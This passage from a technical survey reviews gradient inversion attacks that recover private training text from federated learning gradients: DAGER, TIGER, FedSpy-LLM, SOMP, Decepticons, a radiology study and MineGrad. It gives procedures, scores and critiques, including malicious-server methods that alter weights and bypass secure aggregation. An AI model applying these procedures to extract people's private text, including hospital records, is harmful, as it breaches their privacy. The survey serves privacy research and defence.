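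DAGER also perfectly recovered single court documents from GPT-2 gradients when the documents were truncated to 512 tokens, which is below the limit of 768. LAMP's ROUGE-1 on the same task was 10.1.

With one text, DAGER is faster on BERT than on GPT-2 because it doesn't need to search. With eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews, it is slower on BERT, taking almost two hours per batch compared with about two minutes on GPT-2. LAMP took 50 minutes on BERT.

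### TIGER: making the distance smaller step by step

DAGER's fixed thresholds make it sensitive to rounding. Suppose rounding changed the first column in the toy example from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 2.01). The columns would no longer lie in one plane, and every candidate would pass. The attacker could recover a plane by dropping the weakest direction, but it would be slightly tilted, and the true inputs would lie slightly outside it.

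BF16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps only two or three significant digits, so its rounding errors are far larger than a threshold of 0.00001. When Kalikman and colleagues ran DAGER on gradients stored in BF16, its ROUGE-1 fell to zero. Even with full-precision gradients, they had to raise DAGER's second-layer threshold from 0.001 to 0.1 for the Gemma 3 model they attacked, because the original value rejected correct tokens.

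Their own attack, TIGER, has no pass mark. It treats the distance as a quantity to minimise, adjusting a vector in small steps as gradient matching does. In a decoder, it recovers one token at a time:

1. Draw 500 starting vectors that resemble the embeddings usually found at this position in Wikipedia text.
2. Place each one after the tokens already recovered and run it through the model's first layers.
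3. At each layer, scale the resulting vector to length 1 and measure its squared distance from the span of that layer's gradient.
4. Add up the distances over 15 layers, and adjust the starting vector to reduce the sum. Do this 3,000 times.
5. Keep the vector with the smallest sum. Once the whole batch is done, replace each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

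The scaling in step 3 stops the search from reducing the distance by shrinking the vector toward zero. The search needs the extra layers because it is no longer limited to real tokens. In the toy example, every point in the plane has a distance of 0, including (1, 1, 2), which is not an input. DAGER would accept such a point only if it were a token's embedding, whereas TIGER has to use the deeper layers to rule it out. Kalikman and colleagues found that recovery improved quickly over the first few layers and levelled off after 10 to 15.

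When a batch contains several texts, every true first token is an equally good solution, and the search could keep returning the same one. TIGER therefore penalizes a new first token if it lies in directions that earlier first tokens already cover. In a test with four texts and a noisy gradient, removing this penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 54.9 to 32.0.

In an encoder, TIGER has to adjust all the tokens of all the texts together, which creates a similar problem. If both vectors in the toy example became (1, 0, 1), each would lie in the plane, but the attacker would have found only one of the two inputs. TIGER therefore also measures the distance in the opposite direction, from the gradient's span to the span of the recovered vectors. Two copies of (1, 0, 1) span only a line in the plane, so the loss stays above zero. Without this term, ROUGE-1 for batches of four fell from 72.2 to 41.4, and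 in three of ten attacks all four recovered texts were versions of the same original.

TIGER assumes the attacker knows the number of texts and the length of each, whereas DAGER determines the lengths itself. Neither attack needs the labels or the gradient of the embedding table, and both work only when there are fewer tokens than hidden dimensions.

On single texts of 16 tokens, TIGER's ROUGE-1 on Gemma 3 was 98.8 and DAGER's was 93.7. With only ten texts, that gap is about eight tokens. The encoder result is more important, with TIGER scoring 90.8 on EmbeddingGemma and LAMP 9.8. Kalikman and colleagues did not run DAGER on EmbeddingGemma. This model introduces position inside the attention layers, so the first-layer test would give only an unordered list of tokens, and two texts of 16 tokens would leave about 10³⁵ arrangements to check.

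TIGER needs a lot of computation, mainly because it takes so many steps. With 500 starts and 3,000 steps each, it makes 1.5 million updates for every token in a decoder, although a graphics card can process many starts at once. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

### FedSpy-LLM: the distance as a guide for gradient matching

Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FEDSPY-LLM*, add the same distance to ordinary gradient matching. Their attack, FedSpy-LLM, starts from made-up embeddings and minimises

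L_rec + γ · ‖QQᵀx − x‖

Here x is a made-up embedding, and L_rec is a cosine loss like LAMP's, except that layers with larger gradients count more. Q is a matrix of perpendicular directions, not the queries, and the attacker gets it by decomposing the first layer's query gradient. The second term is the distance from x to the gradient's span, and γ controls how much it counts. An implementation must cut Q down to the rank of the gradient, because the full Q of a square matrix spans the whole space, which would make every distance 0.

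The attack keeps each embedding within the range of values found in the vocabulary. If the client trains only small added modules, the attack also penalizes directions that the gradient does not cover. According to the paper's description, the distance term already measures these directions, so the penalty seems to strengthen that term rather than add information.

The optimisation gives a set of tokens whose order is unreliable. To order them, the attacker tries each token in the first position, computes the gradient of the resulting partial sentence and keeps the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the client's. The attacker then repeats this with the remaining tokens for each later position. A text of 20 tokens takes 210 comparisons.

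The theory behind both stages has gaps. According to the paper's second theorem, the inputs lie in the gradient's span whenever the gradient has less than full rank. The toy example with two identical output gradients is a counterexample, since its gradient had rank 1 and both inputs lay outside the span. The theorem also needs DAGER's condition on the output gradients.

The theorem about word order doesn't justify the method either, because it compares a wrongly ordered beginning with the correct one, which the attacker doesn't have. It would have to show that a correctly ordered beginning matches the full gradient better than a wrongly ordered one does. The ordering step may still work, but only the experiments support it.

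Meerza and colleagues assume a passive attacker who sees each client's gradient separately. For classification tasks, they estimate the labels from the gradient of the final layer. They state that the attacker must also convert a classification model to next-word prediction before ordering the tokens. It is unclear how this would help, because the client's gradient still comes from the classification task. If the client also had to train on the new task, the attacker would no longer be passive.

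For single texts on BERT, FedSpy-LLM is less accurate than DAGER when the texts are short, with ROUGE-2 scores of 93.9 against 99.3 on CoLA and 82.6 against 99.1 on Rotten Tomatoes. It did better on clinical notes, scoring 56.7 against DAGER's 42.2. Its main advantage is that it doesn't enumerate sentences, so the computation it needs on encoders doesn't increase sharply with batch size.

The paper gives this cost as B·P·d², which looks like the cost of a single optimisation step rather than of the whole attack. It also lists DAGER's cost on encoders as growing with V^P, as if DAGER tried every sentence the vocabulary allows, but DAGER's first-layer test cuts the candidate tokens from V to roughly B before the enumeration begins.

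### SOMP: choosing sentences that add up to the gradient

The remaining attack, SOMP, uses the spans only to propose candidate sentences. It then chooses the few whose combined gradients best match what the client sent. *SOMP* describes three stages.

Each head in an attention layer has its own slice of the query weights. To collect candidate tokens, SOMP gives every token a score that combines its average distance from the spans of the informative heads, how consistent that distance is across heads, and a pattern of near-zero values in the feed-forward layer's gradient. It keeps the best 960 tokens for a single text and 3,200 for batches of 16 or more.

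DAGER's theorem doesn't cover this score. SOMP measures the distance among query vectors, which in GPT-2 have only 64 dimensions per head, so a text of 64 tokens may fill that space. The score therefore ranks tokens but cannot prove that any of them was in the text.

SOMP combines the tokens into sentences with a beam search. The search gives higher scores to beginnings that fit the second layer's spans and are fluent according to the model, and it penalises repetition. SOMP then groups nearly identical sentences and keeps one from each group.

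**Choosing among them.** The attacker computes the full gradient of each proposed sentence and applies orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Pick the sentence whose gradient is most closely aligned with the part of the client's gradient that is still unexplained.
2. Recalculate the weights of all the sentences picked so far, so that together they fit the client's gradient as well as possible.
3. Subtract the fitted gradient, and repeat until almost nothing is left or there are B sentences.

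For example, suppose two private texts have the gradients (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the client sends their average, (1, 0.5, 0). A false candidate has the gradient (1, 0, 2). The alignment scores are 1 for the first text, 0.5 for the second and 0.45 for the false candidate. The attacker picks the first text with a weight of 0.5, which leaves (0, 0.5, 0), and then the second text with the same weight, which leaves zero.

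The procedure can also go wrong. A sentence that mixes words from both texts might have the gradient (1, 1, 0). Its score would be 1.06, so the attacker would pick it first, and the procedure has no step for undoing a choice. The attacker also cannot choose a sentence that the beam search didn't produce.

SOMP needs to know the number of texts but not their labels. It gives every candidate the same made-up label, and the paper reports that this hardly affects the ranking. With two classes, a wrong label reverses and rescales a sentence's gradient but keeps it on the same line, which matching pursuit can handle because it allows negative weights. For example, if the model predicts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the output error is (−0.3, 0.3) when the first class is right and (0.7, −0.7) when the second is. With more classes, a wrong label would also move the gradient off the original line.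 All three of the paper's main datasets have two classes.

For a single text, SOMP offers little advantage over DAGER. On film reviews of up to 512 tokens with the GPT-J model, ROUGE-1 was 99.5 for SOMP and 99.2 for DAGER. SOMP is meant for batches of long texts, where whether it is faster depends on the beam width, the number of partial sentences the beam search keeps. For 16 film reviews on GPT-2, DAGER took 1,127 seconds per batch, while SOMP took 672 seconds with a beam width of 4 and 1,308 seconds with a width of 16.

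The faster setting is less accurate. In a test with eight reviews on GPT-J, widening the beam from 4 to 12 raised the score from 59.9 to 79.3. The paper labels this score ROUGE-L, but some of the ROUGE-L figures in its main results are identical to the ROUGE-2 figures in its appendix.

Running times from different papers are not comparable either. *SOMP* reports that DAGER takes 3 seconds to recover one CoLA sentence on GPT-2, while the total in DAGER's own paper works out to 54 seconds per sentence on a different graphics card.

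## Recovery by a server that alters the model

In the attacks described so far, the attacker had to work with whatever mixture of inputs the client's gradient contained. A malicious server can prevent the mixing because it chooses the weights at which the client computes the gradient. Wang and Li explain in *Hear No Evil* (2025) that such attacks were developed because passive ones are limited and do worse when clients take several training steps before sending anything.

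*Decepticons* applied the idea to transformers. Its server changes only the weights, so the client receives a standard architecture with unusual weight values.

### Keeping the inputs apart

The toy layer at the start had two inputs, (2, 3) and (4, 1), and one output. Dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gave the average of the two inputs. Suppose the layer has two neurons instead, each consisting of one output and an activation function that turns negative values into zero. When an input leaves a neuron at zero, it adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If the server can make the first neuron respond only to (2, 3) and the second only to (4, 1), the client sends:

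| Neuron | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | (2, 3) |
| Second | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | (4, 1) |

Because the server doesn't know the private inputs in advance, it in effect gives each neuron a narrow range of possible inputs, which it estimates from public text. The server recovers an input cleanly if no other input falls in the same range. If two inputs share a range, the ratio is a mixture of them, as before.

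When n tokens fall at random into K equally likely ranges, the share that are alone in their range is about e^(−n/K). *Decepticons* uses the feed-forward layers of every block, which have 36,864 neurons in total in the smallest GPT-2, so about 85% of 6,000 tokens would be alone. The number of neurons therefore limits this attack, whereas the hidden dimension of 768 limits DAGER.

### From vectors to sentences

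The server now has a set of vectors and must match each one to its text, position and token. To separate the texts, it also alters the attention step so that every token in a text picks up the same mark from the text's first token, and then groups the vectors by mark. Two texts that begin with the same word would presumably get the same mark, so the server could mix up medical notes written from a template.

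Next, the attacker works out the position of each recovered vector. The position vectors are part of the model, so the attacker knows them. Suppose the vectors for positions 1 and 2 are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and a recovered vector is (1, 12). It points almost the same way as the second, so the attacker assigns it to position 2 and subtracts (0, 10). The remainder, (1, 2), should be close to the embedding of a token in the bag, which the attacker has already read from the embedding table's gradient. In both matching steps, the attacker looks for the assignment with the best total fit instead of matching each vector separately.

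Mixed vectors leave some positions empty. The attack fills each one with the best-matching vector available, even if it has already used that vector elsewhere, so the recovered text has wrong words scattered through it. Fowl and colleagues recovered a Wikipedia article of about 6,000 tokens from GPT-2 with 84.1% of the tokens in the right position. One recovered sentence reads "Optimus Prime was stomp the first of released from Has De in 1984". The name and the year are correct, and a reader can guess most of the rest.

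### Reading three scores together

Fowl and colleagues report position accuracy, BLEU and ROUGE-L side by side, and the differences between these scores indicate what kind of errors an attack makes. If a share p of the tokens is right and the errors are scattered at random, position accuracy is p and ROUGE-L is at least p. An n-gram matches only if all n of its tokens are right, which happens with probability pⁿ. BLEU is then roughly

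(p · p² · p³ · p⁴)^(1/4) = p^2.5

If 90% of the tokens were right and the errors were scattered at random, BLEU would be about 0.77. If the errors were all in one stretch, few n-grams would contain both right and wrong tokens, and BLEU would be close to 0.9.

On single texts of 512 tokens, the attack recovered 93.4% of GPT-2's input tokens in their correct positions. This fell to 81.3% when the client used dropout. Fowl and colleagues left dropout off in their main tests because a server that alters the model can also disable dropout in standard software.

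### The radiology study

Parampottupadam and colleagues, at the German Cancer Research Center, tested a related attack on medical text. They divided discharge summaries, diagnostic reports and 1,500 chest X-ray reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection among six simulated clients, which trained a small three-layer transformer with a hidden dimension of 96. The researchers changed only the tokenizer, using those of GPT-2, Llama 2 and RadBERT, a radiology model.

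Their server has more power than the one in *Decepticons* because it changes the architecture. It inserts a module with 1,000 neurons directly after the embedding table, before attention mixes the tokens. It also receives each client's gradient separately, and no client uses any defence.

Batch size here is the number of 32-token windows in a batch, and one report fills 5 to 40 windows. A batch of 64 may therefore hold text from only a few patients. The table gives average scores over five runs at this batch size, the smallest tested. Larger batches gave lower scores.

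| Text | Tokenizer | Exact sentences | Sentence-level BLEU | Corpus-level BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | GPT-2 | 42.1% | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Discharge summaries | RadBERT | 42.3% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 2 | 39.4% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Diagnostic reports | GPT-2 | 41.4% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Diagnostic reports | RadBERT | 41.5% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
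| Diagnostic reports | Llama 2 | 38.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Chest X-ray reports | GPT-2 | 40.5% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Chest X-ray reports | RadBERT | 43.5% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Chest X-ray reports | Llama 2 | 39.0% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

In four of the nine rows, ROUGE-L is lower than the exact sentence rate by more than rounding can explain. Every exact sentence has a ROUGE-L of 1, so the average ROUGE-L cannot be lower than the exact sentence rate if both are calculated over the same sentences. ROUGE-L may have been computed on other units, such as the 32-token windows.

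The researchers also reran the whole experiment to get data for significance tests. At batch size 64, exact sentence rates rose to between 64.7% and 74.7%, which is 23 to 34 percentage points higher than in the original runs, and ROUGE-L was between 0.67 and 0.76. The researchers kept the original figures as their main result and didn't explain the gap.

In the second set of runs, ROUGE-L is only slightly above the exact sentence rate. If both measures cover the same sentences, those not recovered exactly had an average ROUGE-L of no more than about 0.06, so a sentence was recovered either whole or hardly at all. The paper's printed examples look different. One discharge letter of about 100 words has eight marked gaps spread across it, including the "not" in "Do not drive". The researchers used the original text to position these gaps, which an attacker could not do.

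The paper also treats a batch of 64 as free of collisions because 64 is less than 1,000, but the neurons sort tokens, and 64 windows contain 2,048 tokens. By the formula above, only about 13% of them would avoid a collision. Collisions between repeated words would do no harm if the module receives embeddings without positions, since the average of identical vectors is the same vector. But then the vectors could not carry the position information that the paper's matching step relies on. The study shows that a server with this much control can recover many whole sentences from hospital text, but it leaves the rate uncertain.

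### Why the radiology tokenizer leaked more clinical terms

Parampottupadam and colleagues recovered more clinical terms with RadBERT's tokenizer than with GPT-2's, which they attribute to how the tokenizers split medical words. RadBERT's vocabulary has "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as one token, so the attacker needs to recover only one vector. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the word into pieces such as "p", "neu", "moth" and "orax", and the attacker must recover all four and put them in the right order. If each token independently had an 80% chance of being recovered correctly, the chance of recovering the whole word would be 80% with RadBERT's tokenizer and 41% with GPT-2's.

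This mechanism is plausible for rare words, but the evidence that the choice of tokenizer affects whole sentences is weak. In the second set of runs, only one of 27 comparisons between tokenizers was statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. In that comparison, GPT-2's tokenizer leaked more than RadBERT's.

### MineGrad: recovering text from LoRA gradients

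Both attacks rely on neurons that an input can switch on or off. LoRA, a cheap and widely used way of fine-tuning large models, doesn't normally provide any. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + B·A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and is usually between 1 and 64. With a hidden dimension of 768 and a rank of 4, the client trains 6,144 numbers instead of the 589,824 in W, and sends gradients only for those 6,144.

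*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) gets around the missing neurons by weighting the tokens unequally. The gradient of each column of B is a weighted sum of the token embeddings. The server alters the pretrained model and the LoRA matrices so that in each column, the token at one chosen position outweighs all the others. In the toy example, averaging (2, 3) and (4, 1) with weights of 1,000 and 1 gives (2.002, 2.998), which is close enough to identify the first input. The server then subtracts the position vector and looks up the nearest token.

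Each column reveals one token, so a block with rank 4 reveals four. To recover 16 tokens, the server uses four blocks and assigns different positions to each. A low rank therefore gives little protection against this attacker if the model has enough blocks.

The main test used 100 texts of 16 tokens from each of five classification datasets, including news, restaurant reviews and questions. The models were BERT and its successor RoBERTa, each in two sizes, with a rank of 4. The ranges cover the five datasets.

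| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.98–1.0 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.98–1.0 | 1.0 |
| BERT-base | 0.98–1.0 | 1.0 |
| BERT-large | 0.73–0.82 | 0.91–0.94 |

BERT-large has a much lower BLEU than the others, but its score corresponds to only one or two wrong tokens per text. One wrong token in the middle of a 16-token text leaves 15 of 16 single tokens, 13 of 15 pairs, 11 of 14 triples and 9 of 13 runs of four correct. That gives a BLEU of 0.82 and a ROUGE-L of 0.94, the same as BERT-large's scores on the news dataset.

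The attack used the same settings for all four models, so BERT-large may need different ones. Sami and colleagues found that on longer texts, replacing each model's word embeddings with more widely spaced ones improved recovery in every case. This suggests that many errors come from rounding to a neighbouring token. In a separate test on GPT-2, BLEU was between 0.96 and 0.99.

A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation. In another test, the server sent its altered LoRA matrices only to the clients it was targeting and gave the others matrices that produced zero gradients, so the sum contained only the targets' gradients. With 25 to 100 clients in the round, the attack still recovered every token of the 16-token texts. Clients could detect this by comparing the models they received, but they normally have no contact with each other.

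### The dispute over realism

Fowl and colleagues consider a malicious server just as realistic as an honest-but-curious one. A server operator who wanted to read users' text could send those users altered weights, and would need to do so for only one round. The rounds before and after could use normal weights, and the next update would overwrite the altered ones. The attacker could also be someone other than the original owner, such as a disgruntled employee, an intruder, or a company that buys the app after users have come to trust it.

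Kalikman and colleagues call the honest-but-curious setting more realistic, partly because clients may be able to audit the model. How easily clients can detect a change depends on what the server altered. A new architecture is easy to notice. For example, the module in the radiology study adds about 193,000 weights, or 1.4% of the model, so a client that knew how many weights to expect would find it by counting them. Parampottupadam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that current production frameworks don't require such a check.

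Altered weights are harder to recognise, because the weights change in every round and the client has no reference copy. Even so, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) concludes that clients can detect the two main classes of malicious-server attack now that researchers understand how they work. On this view, the attacks are dangerous mainly as "zero-day exploits", before anyone knows what to look for. The paper also presents a new attack designed to escape detection.

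*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) then introduced checks that caught this attack and three others. One check looks for layers whose neurons all compute nearly the same thing, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. Another compares the new model's losses on the client's data with those of the model the client kept from its previous round. In the paper's tests, accuracy on the client's data collapsed when the server sent an altered model. The four attacks all targeted image models and did not include *Decepticons*.

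Fowl and colleagues conceded that inspecting the weights would reveal their attack as published, but argued that such checks always lag behind because an attacker can disguise the patterns that clients have learned to look for. Since then, each check has followed the attack it detects, which supports their argument. Carletti and colleagues also report that the detection measure proposed in *Hiding in Plain Sight* misses some older attacks and raises false alarms.

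Comparing losses is harder to evade than looking for known patterns, because it tests whether the model still works. It should detect MineGrad, whose altered model predicts the same class for every text. Sami and colleagues do not try to preserve accuracy. They argue that users rarely verify a pretrained model they download, that phones train unattended at night, and that accuracy is low in early rounds regardless. A client in its first round also has no earlier model to compare with.

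Some attacks may pass the comparison too. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious adapter that leaves the model's performance unchanged, and reports recovering 59% to 79% of fine-tuning texts with high semantic similarity. A client that inspected the adapter itself might still find unusual weights.

The threat therefore depends mostly on the client's software. A hospital can insist on checking each model before training it, but a phone owner must rely on whatever checks were included by the app's developer, who may also run the server.

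### Why these scores do not compare with honest-but-curious ones

The scores above measure text recovered from gradients after the server has altered the model to extract it, whereas scores from honest-but-curious attacks measure recovery from the gradients a client sends in ordinary training. The server can also switch off dropout, space out the word embeddings and remove other clients' contributions from the summed gradients.

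Scores for attacks that alter the model aren't equivalent to scores for attacks that don't, even when both are tested on the same model and texts. Fowl and colleagues ran TAG and their own attack, *Decepticons*, on the same three-layer transformer, one text at a time. TAG's position accuracy fell below 20% almost as soon as the texts grew longer, while that of *Decepticons* remained high beyond 1,000 tokens. The gap measures the value of controlling the weights and doesn't show that *Decepticons* has the better search method, since it would not work at all on the unaltered model TAG has to attack.

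Parampottupadam and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on leakage without defences, but their second set of runs, with the same attack and assumptions, recovered far more sentences at batch size 64. The rates are therefore not an upper bound, although the assumptions about the attacker are close to the worst case. They expect much lower rates where clients verify the model and the server has access only to sums.

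## How recovery changes with sequence length and batch size

Longer texts and larger batches both put more tokens into the gradient, but they make recovery harder in different ways. An attack may recover far more of one 128-token text than of eight 16-token texts, or the reverse, even though the total number of tokens is the same. The result depends on the method and on whether the model is an encoder or a decoder.

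Unless otherwise noted, the attacker in this section is an honest-but-curious server that receives one client's gradient, and scores are out of 100.

### Gradient matching

Balunović and colleagues ran LAMP on BERT-base with batches of one, two and four texts. The table shows the version that uses TAG's distance, which performed better than the cosine version on larger batches. Each cell gives ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-L.

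| Dataset and typical length | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 5–9 words | 87.5 / 73.2 | 78.0 / 63.7 | 66.2 / 55.2 |
| SST-2, 3–13 words | 88.6 / 75.7 | 82.5 / 70.8 | 69.5 / 59.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 14–27 words | 51.4 / 34.3 | 46.3 / 32.7 | 35.1 / 27.2 |

On CoLA, each doubling of the batch lowers ROUGE-L by 8 to 10 points. The cosine version scores higher on a single sentence, at 76.2, but falls to 48.0 with four. Testing only single texts would therefore make the cosine version look better, although it does worse on batches.

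Longer texts lower the scores even more. LAMP scored 59.9 on four SST-2 texts, which contain about 32 words in total, but 34.3 on a single Rotten Tomatoes review of about 20 words. Even the cosine version scored only 43.1 on the review. Both datasets consist of film reviews, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap. It may be partly because LAMP tries a fixed number of random rearrangements, while longer texts have more possible ones.

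*SOMP* tested GRAB on GPT-2, and the results show the same pattern. GRAB's ROUGE-1 fell from 88.6 for one CoLA sentence to 73.6 for eight. For a single IMDB film review truncated to 512 tokens, it was 37.3.

The rate of decline also depends on the model. In *DAGER*'s tests, increasing the batch from one CoLA sentence to two lowered LAMP's ROUGE-1 from 89.6 to 77.8 on BERT, but from 73.3 to 26.8 on GPT-2. The implementation matters too. With four CoLA sentences on BERT-base, Meerza and colleagues measured a ROUGE-1 of 39.8 for LAMP, while *DAGER* reports 66.2. A steep decline in a baseline may therefore mean that the evaluators did not tune it for larger batches.

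### The span test and the token limit

DAGER works as intended only if the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension d. The average text in a batch of B must therefore be shorter than d/B tokens:

| Hidden dimension | Batch 16 | Batch 32 | Batch 64 | Batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (GPT-2) | 48 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 1,280 (GPT-2 Large) | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 |

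DAGER's ROUGE-1 on Rotten Tomatoes reviews fell from 98.0 with 32 reviews to 2.8 with 64. A typical review has at least 14 words by Balunović and colleagues' count, and therefore at least 14 tokens. Sixty-four such reviews have at least 896 tokens, which exceeds GPT-2's limit of 768. With 32 reviews, the limit allows an average of 24 tokens each, enough for a review of average length.

The same calculation explains most of the paper's other results. The ratios in the table below are the estimated number of words in each batch divided by d. The estimates use the midpoint of each dataset's typical length range (7 words for CoLA, 8 for SST-2 and 20.5 for Rotten Tomatoes). Texts have more tokens than words, so the true ratios are somewhat higher. Each score is an average over 100 batches, and the task is sorting texts into two classes.

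| Model | Dataset | Batch | Words ÷ d | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | CoLA | 64 | 0.58 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotten Tomatoes | 128 | 0.64 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | 64 | 0.67 | 92.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 32 | 0.85 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | Rotten Tomatoes | 64 | 1.03 | 44.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-2 | CoLA | 128 | 1.17 | 30.3 | 14.6 |
| GPT-2 | SST-2 | 128 | 1.33 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
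| GPT-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 64 | 1.71 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | Rotten Tomatoes | 128 | 2.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 128 | 3.42 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only one pair of rows is out of order, probably because the estimates are rough. A batch of 128 exceeds GPT-2's limit on all three datasets but causes no problem on Llama 2, so the statement "DAGER handles batches of 128" is not very informative unless it also gives the model and the length of the texts.

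Other changes to the setup made little difference. With 32 reviews, ROUGE-1 was 96.4 after two passes of fine-tuning and 99.6 when the task was next-token prediction. With 64 reviews, the scores were 0.8 and 2.3.

The larger model leaks more text, but the attack takes longer. For 128 reviews on Llama 2, the paper's total running time works out to about five hours per batch. On GPT-2, the attack took about six minutes per batch with 32 reviews but only one minute with 64, because it usually found nothing it could use in the larger batches. If a run on a large batch is unusually short, the evaluator should check whether the attack has failed.

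### What happens just past the limit

According to *DAGER*, the attack's effectiveness decreases only gradually once the batch exceeds the limit. The drop in the table above, where ROUGE-1 falls from 98.0 to 2.8 when the batch doubles, looks abrupt because doubling skips the batch sizes just past the limit.

The paper's test of the rank cutoff gives some evidence about that region. Without the cutoff, DAGER simply gives up and scores zero when the gradient spans the whole space. For 64 SST-2 texts on GPT-2, ROUGE-1 was 75.0 without the cutoff, with a 95% margin of 8.7 points. If 75 of the 100 batches had scored 100 and the other 25 had scored 0, the standard deviation would be 43.3, and the margin would be

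2 × 43.3 / √100 = 8.7

This matches the reported margin, so the average of 75 almost certainly comes from a mix of perfect recoveries and complete failures, with very few batches scoring close to 75.

With the cutoff, the average rose to 92.9. If the 75 successful batches still scored 100, the other 25 must have averaged about 72. For 32 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the same calculation gives about 67 for the six or so batches over the limit. DAGER therefore recovers roughly 70% of the words when a batch is slightly too large. With 64 reviews, every batch was over the limit, most by hundreds of tokens, and almost nothing could be recovered.

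To locate the decline, an evaluator should increase the total number of tokens in small steps around d instead of doubling the batch size each time.

### Encoders reach a different limit first

DAGER's scores fall at much smaller batch sizes on BERT-base than on GPT-2, although the two models have the same hidden dimension. The table gives ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-2. The first four rows come from *DAGER* and the last two from Meerza and colleagues, who reran DAGER to compare it with FedSpy-LLM.

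| Attack, model and dataset | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 4 | Batch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGER, GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.3 | 100 / 99.9 |
| DAGER, BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 96.5 | 66.8 / 50.1 | 37.1 / 11.4 |
| DAGER, BERT, SST-2 | 100 / 100 | 99.3 / 99.0 | 95.6 / 93.0 | 74.1 / 59.8 |
| DAGER, BERT, CoLA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94.0 / 89.9 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
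| DAGER (rerun), BERT, CoLA | 99.6 / 99.3 | 97.8 / 97.1 | 89.6 / 84.9 | 63.6 / 44.3 |
| FedSpy-LLM, BERT, CoLA | 94.5 / 93.9 | 93.7 / 92.1 | 91.9 / 90.4 | 79.8 / 71.9 |

Eight reviews together have about 164 words, far below the limit of 768. The first two rows use the same data, batch sizes and hidden dimension, so the total number of tokens cannot explain the difference between them.

The explanation is that DAGER has to test complete sentences on an encoder, and B texts of n tokens give about Bⁿ of them. The search stays within DAGER's cap of ten million only if the texts have at most

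- 23 tokens in a batch of two
- 11 tokens in a batch of four
- 7 tokens in a batch of eight

These figures ignore DAGER's other shortcuts, but they match the results well. Most Rotten Tomatoes reviews are short enough for a batch of two but too long for a batch of four, and the score drops from 98.1 to 66.8 between those two sizes. Most CoLA sentences are short enough for a batch of four but too long for a batch of eight.

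In this search, text length matters at least as much as batch size. Starting from four texts of ten tokens each, doubling the batch size multiplies the number of combinations by about a thousand, while doubling the length multiplies it by about a million.

FedSpy-LLM doesn't enumerate sentences, and its accuracy declines more slowly than DAGER's as batches grow. It is less accurate than DAGER on one or two CoLA sentences but more accurate on four or eight. Its ROUGE-L also falls, from 92.8 with one sentence to 64.7 with eight, so larger batches disrupt its word order more than its choice of words.

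The ROUGE-L score that Meerza and colleagues report for DAGER on eight Rotten Tomatoes reviews is probably an error. They give 6.8 for both ROUGE-L and ROUGE-2, but 32.3 for ROUGE-1. A ROUGE-L that low would mean the attack had returned the correct words in nearly reverse order.

### The same number of tokens, divided differently

Kalikman and colleagues compared length and batch size most directly, by running TIGER on Wikipedia text with the total number of tokens held fixed. The table gives ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-L for a total of 128 tokens.

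| Texts × tokens | Gemma 3 (decoder), noisy gradient | EmbeddingGemma (encoder), no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 91.2 / 89.4 | 82.1 / 43.8 |
| 2 × 64 | 58.6 / 56.7 | 79.4 / 52.2 |
| 4 × 32 | 42.3 / 40.7 | 72.2 / 54.1 |
| 8 × 16 | 39.7 / 38.9 | 71.0 / 56.7 |

On the decoder, one long text is much easier to recover than several short ones. TIGER builds each text from left to right, and every correct token helps it find the next. For a batch of eight, it must find eight different first tokens, and if it gets one wrong, it usually fails to recover the rest of that text. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are nearly equal because the tokens it recovers are almost always in the right order.

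On the encoder, dividing the text into more pieces lowers ROUGE-1 but raises ROUGE-L, which means the attack recovers slightly fewer of the words but puts more of them in the correct order.

Only the decoder's gradients had noise added, so the two columns are not a fair comparison of decoders with encoders. Without noise, TIGER's ROUGE-1 on the decoder was 92.2 for eight 16-token texts, compared with 98.8 for a single text. Most of the decline in the decoder column therefore comes from the combination of noise and a larger batch. Kalikman and colleagues did not test different lengths on the decoder without noise, so it is unclear how much of the pattern would remain if the noise were removed.

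The encoder results have no such complication. Starting from one text of 16 tokens, with a ROUGE-L of 86.7, they can be extended in two directions:

| Total tokens | One text, growing longer | More texts of 16 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
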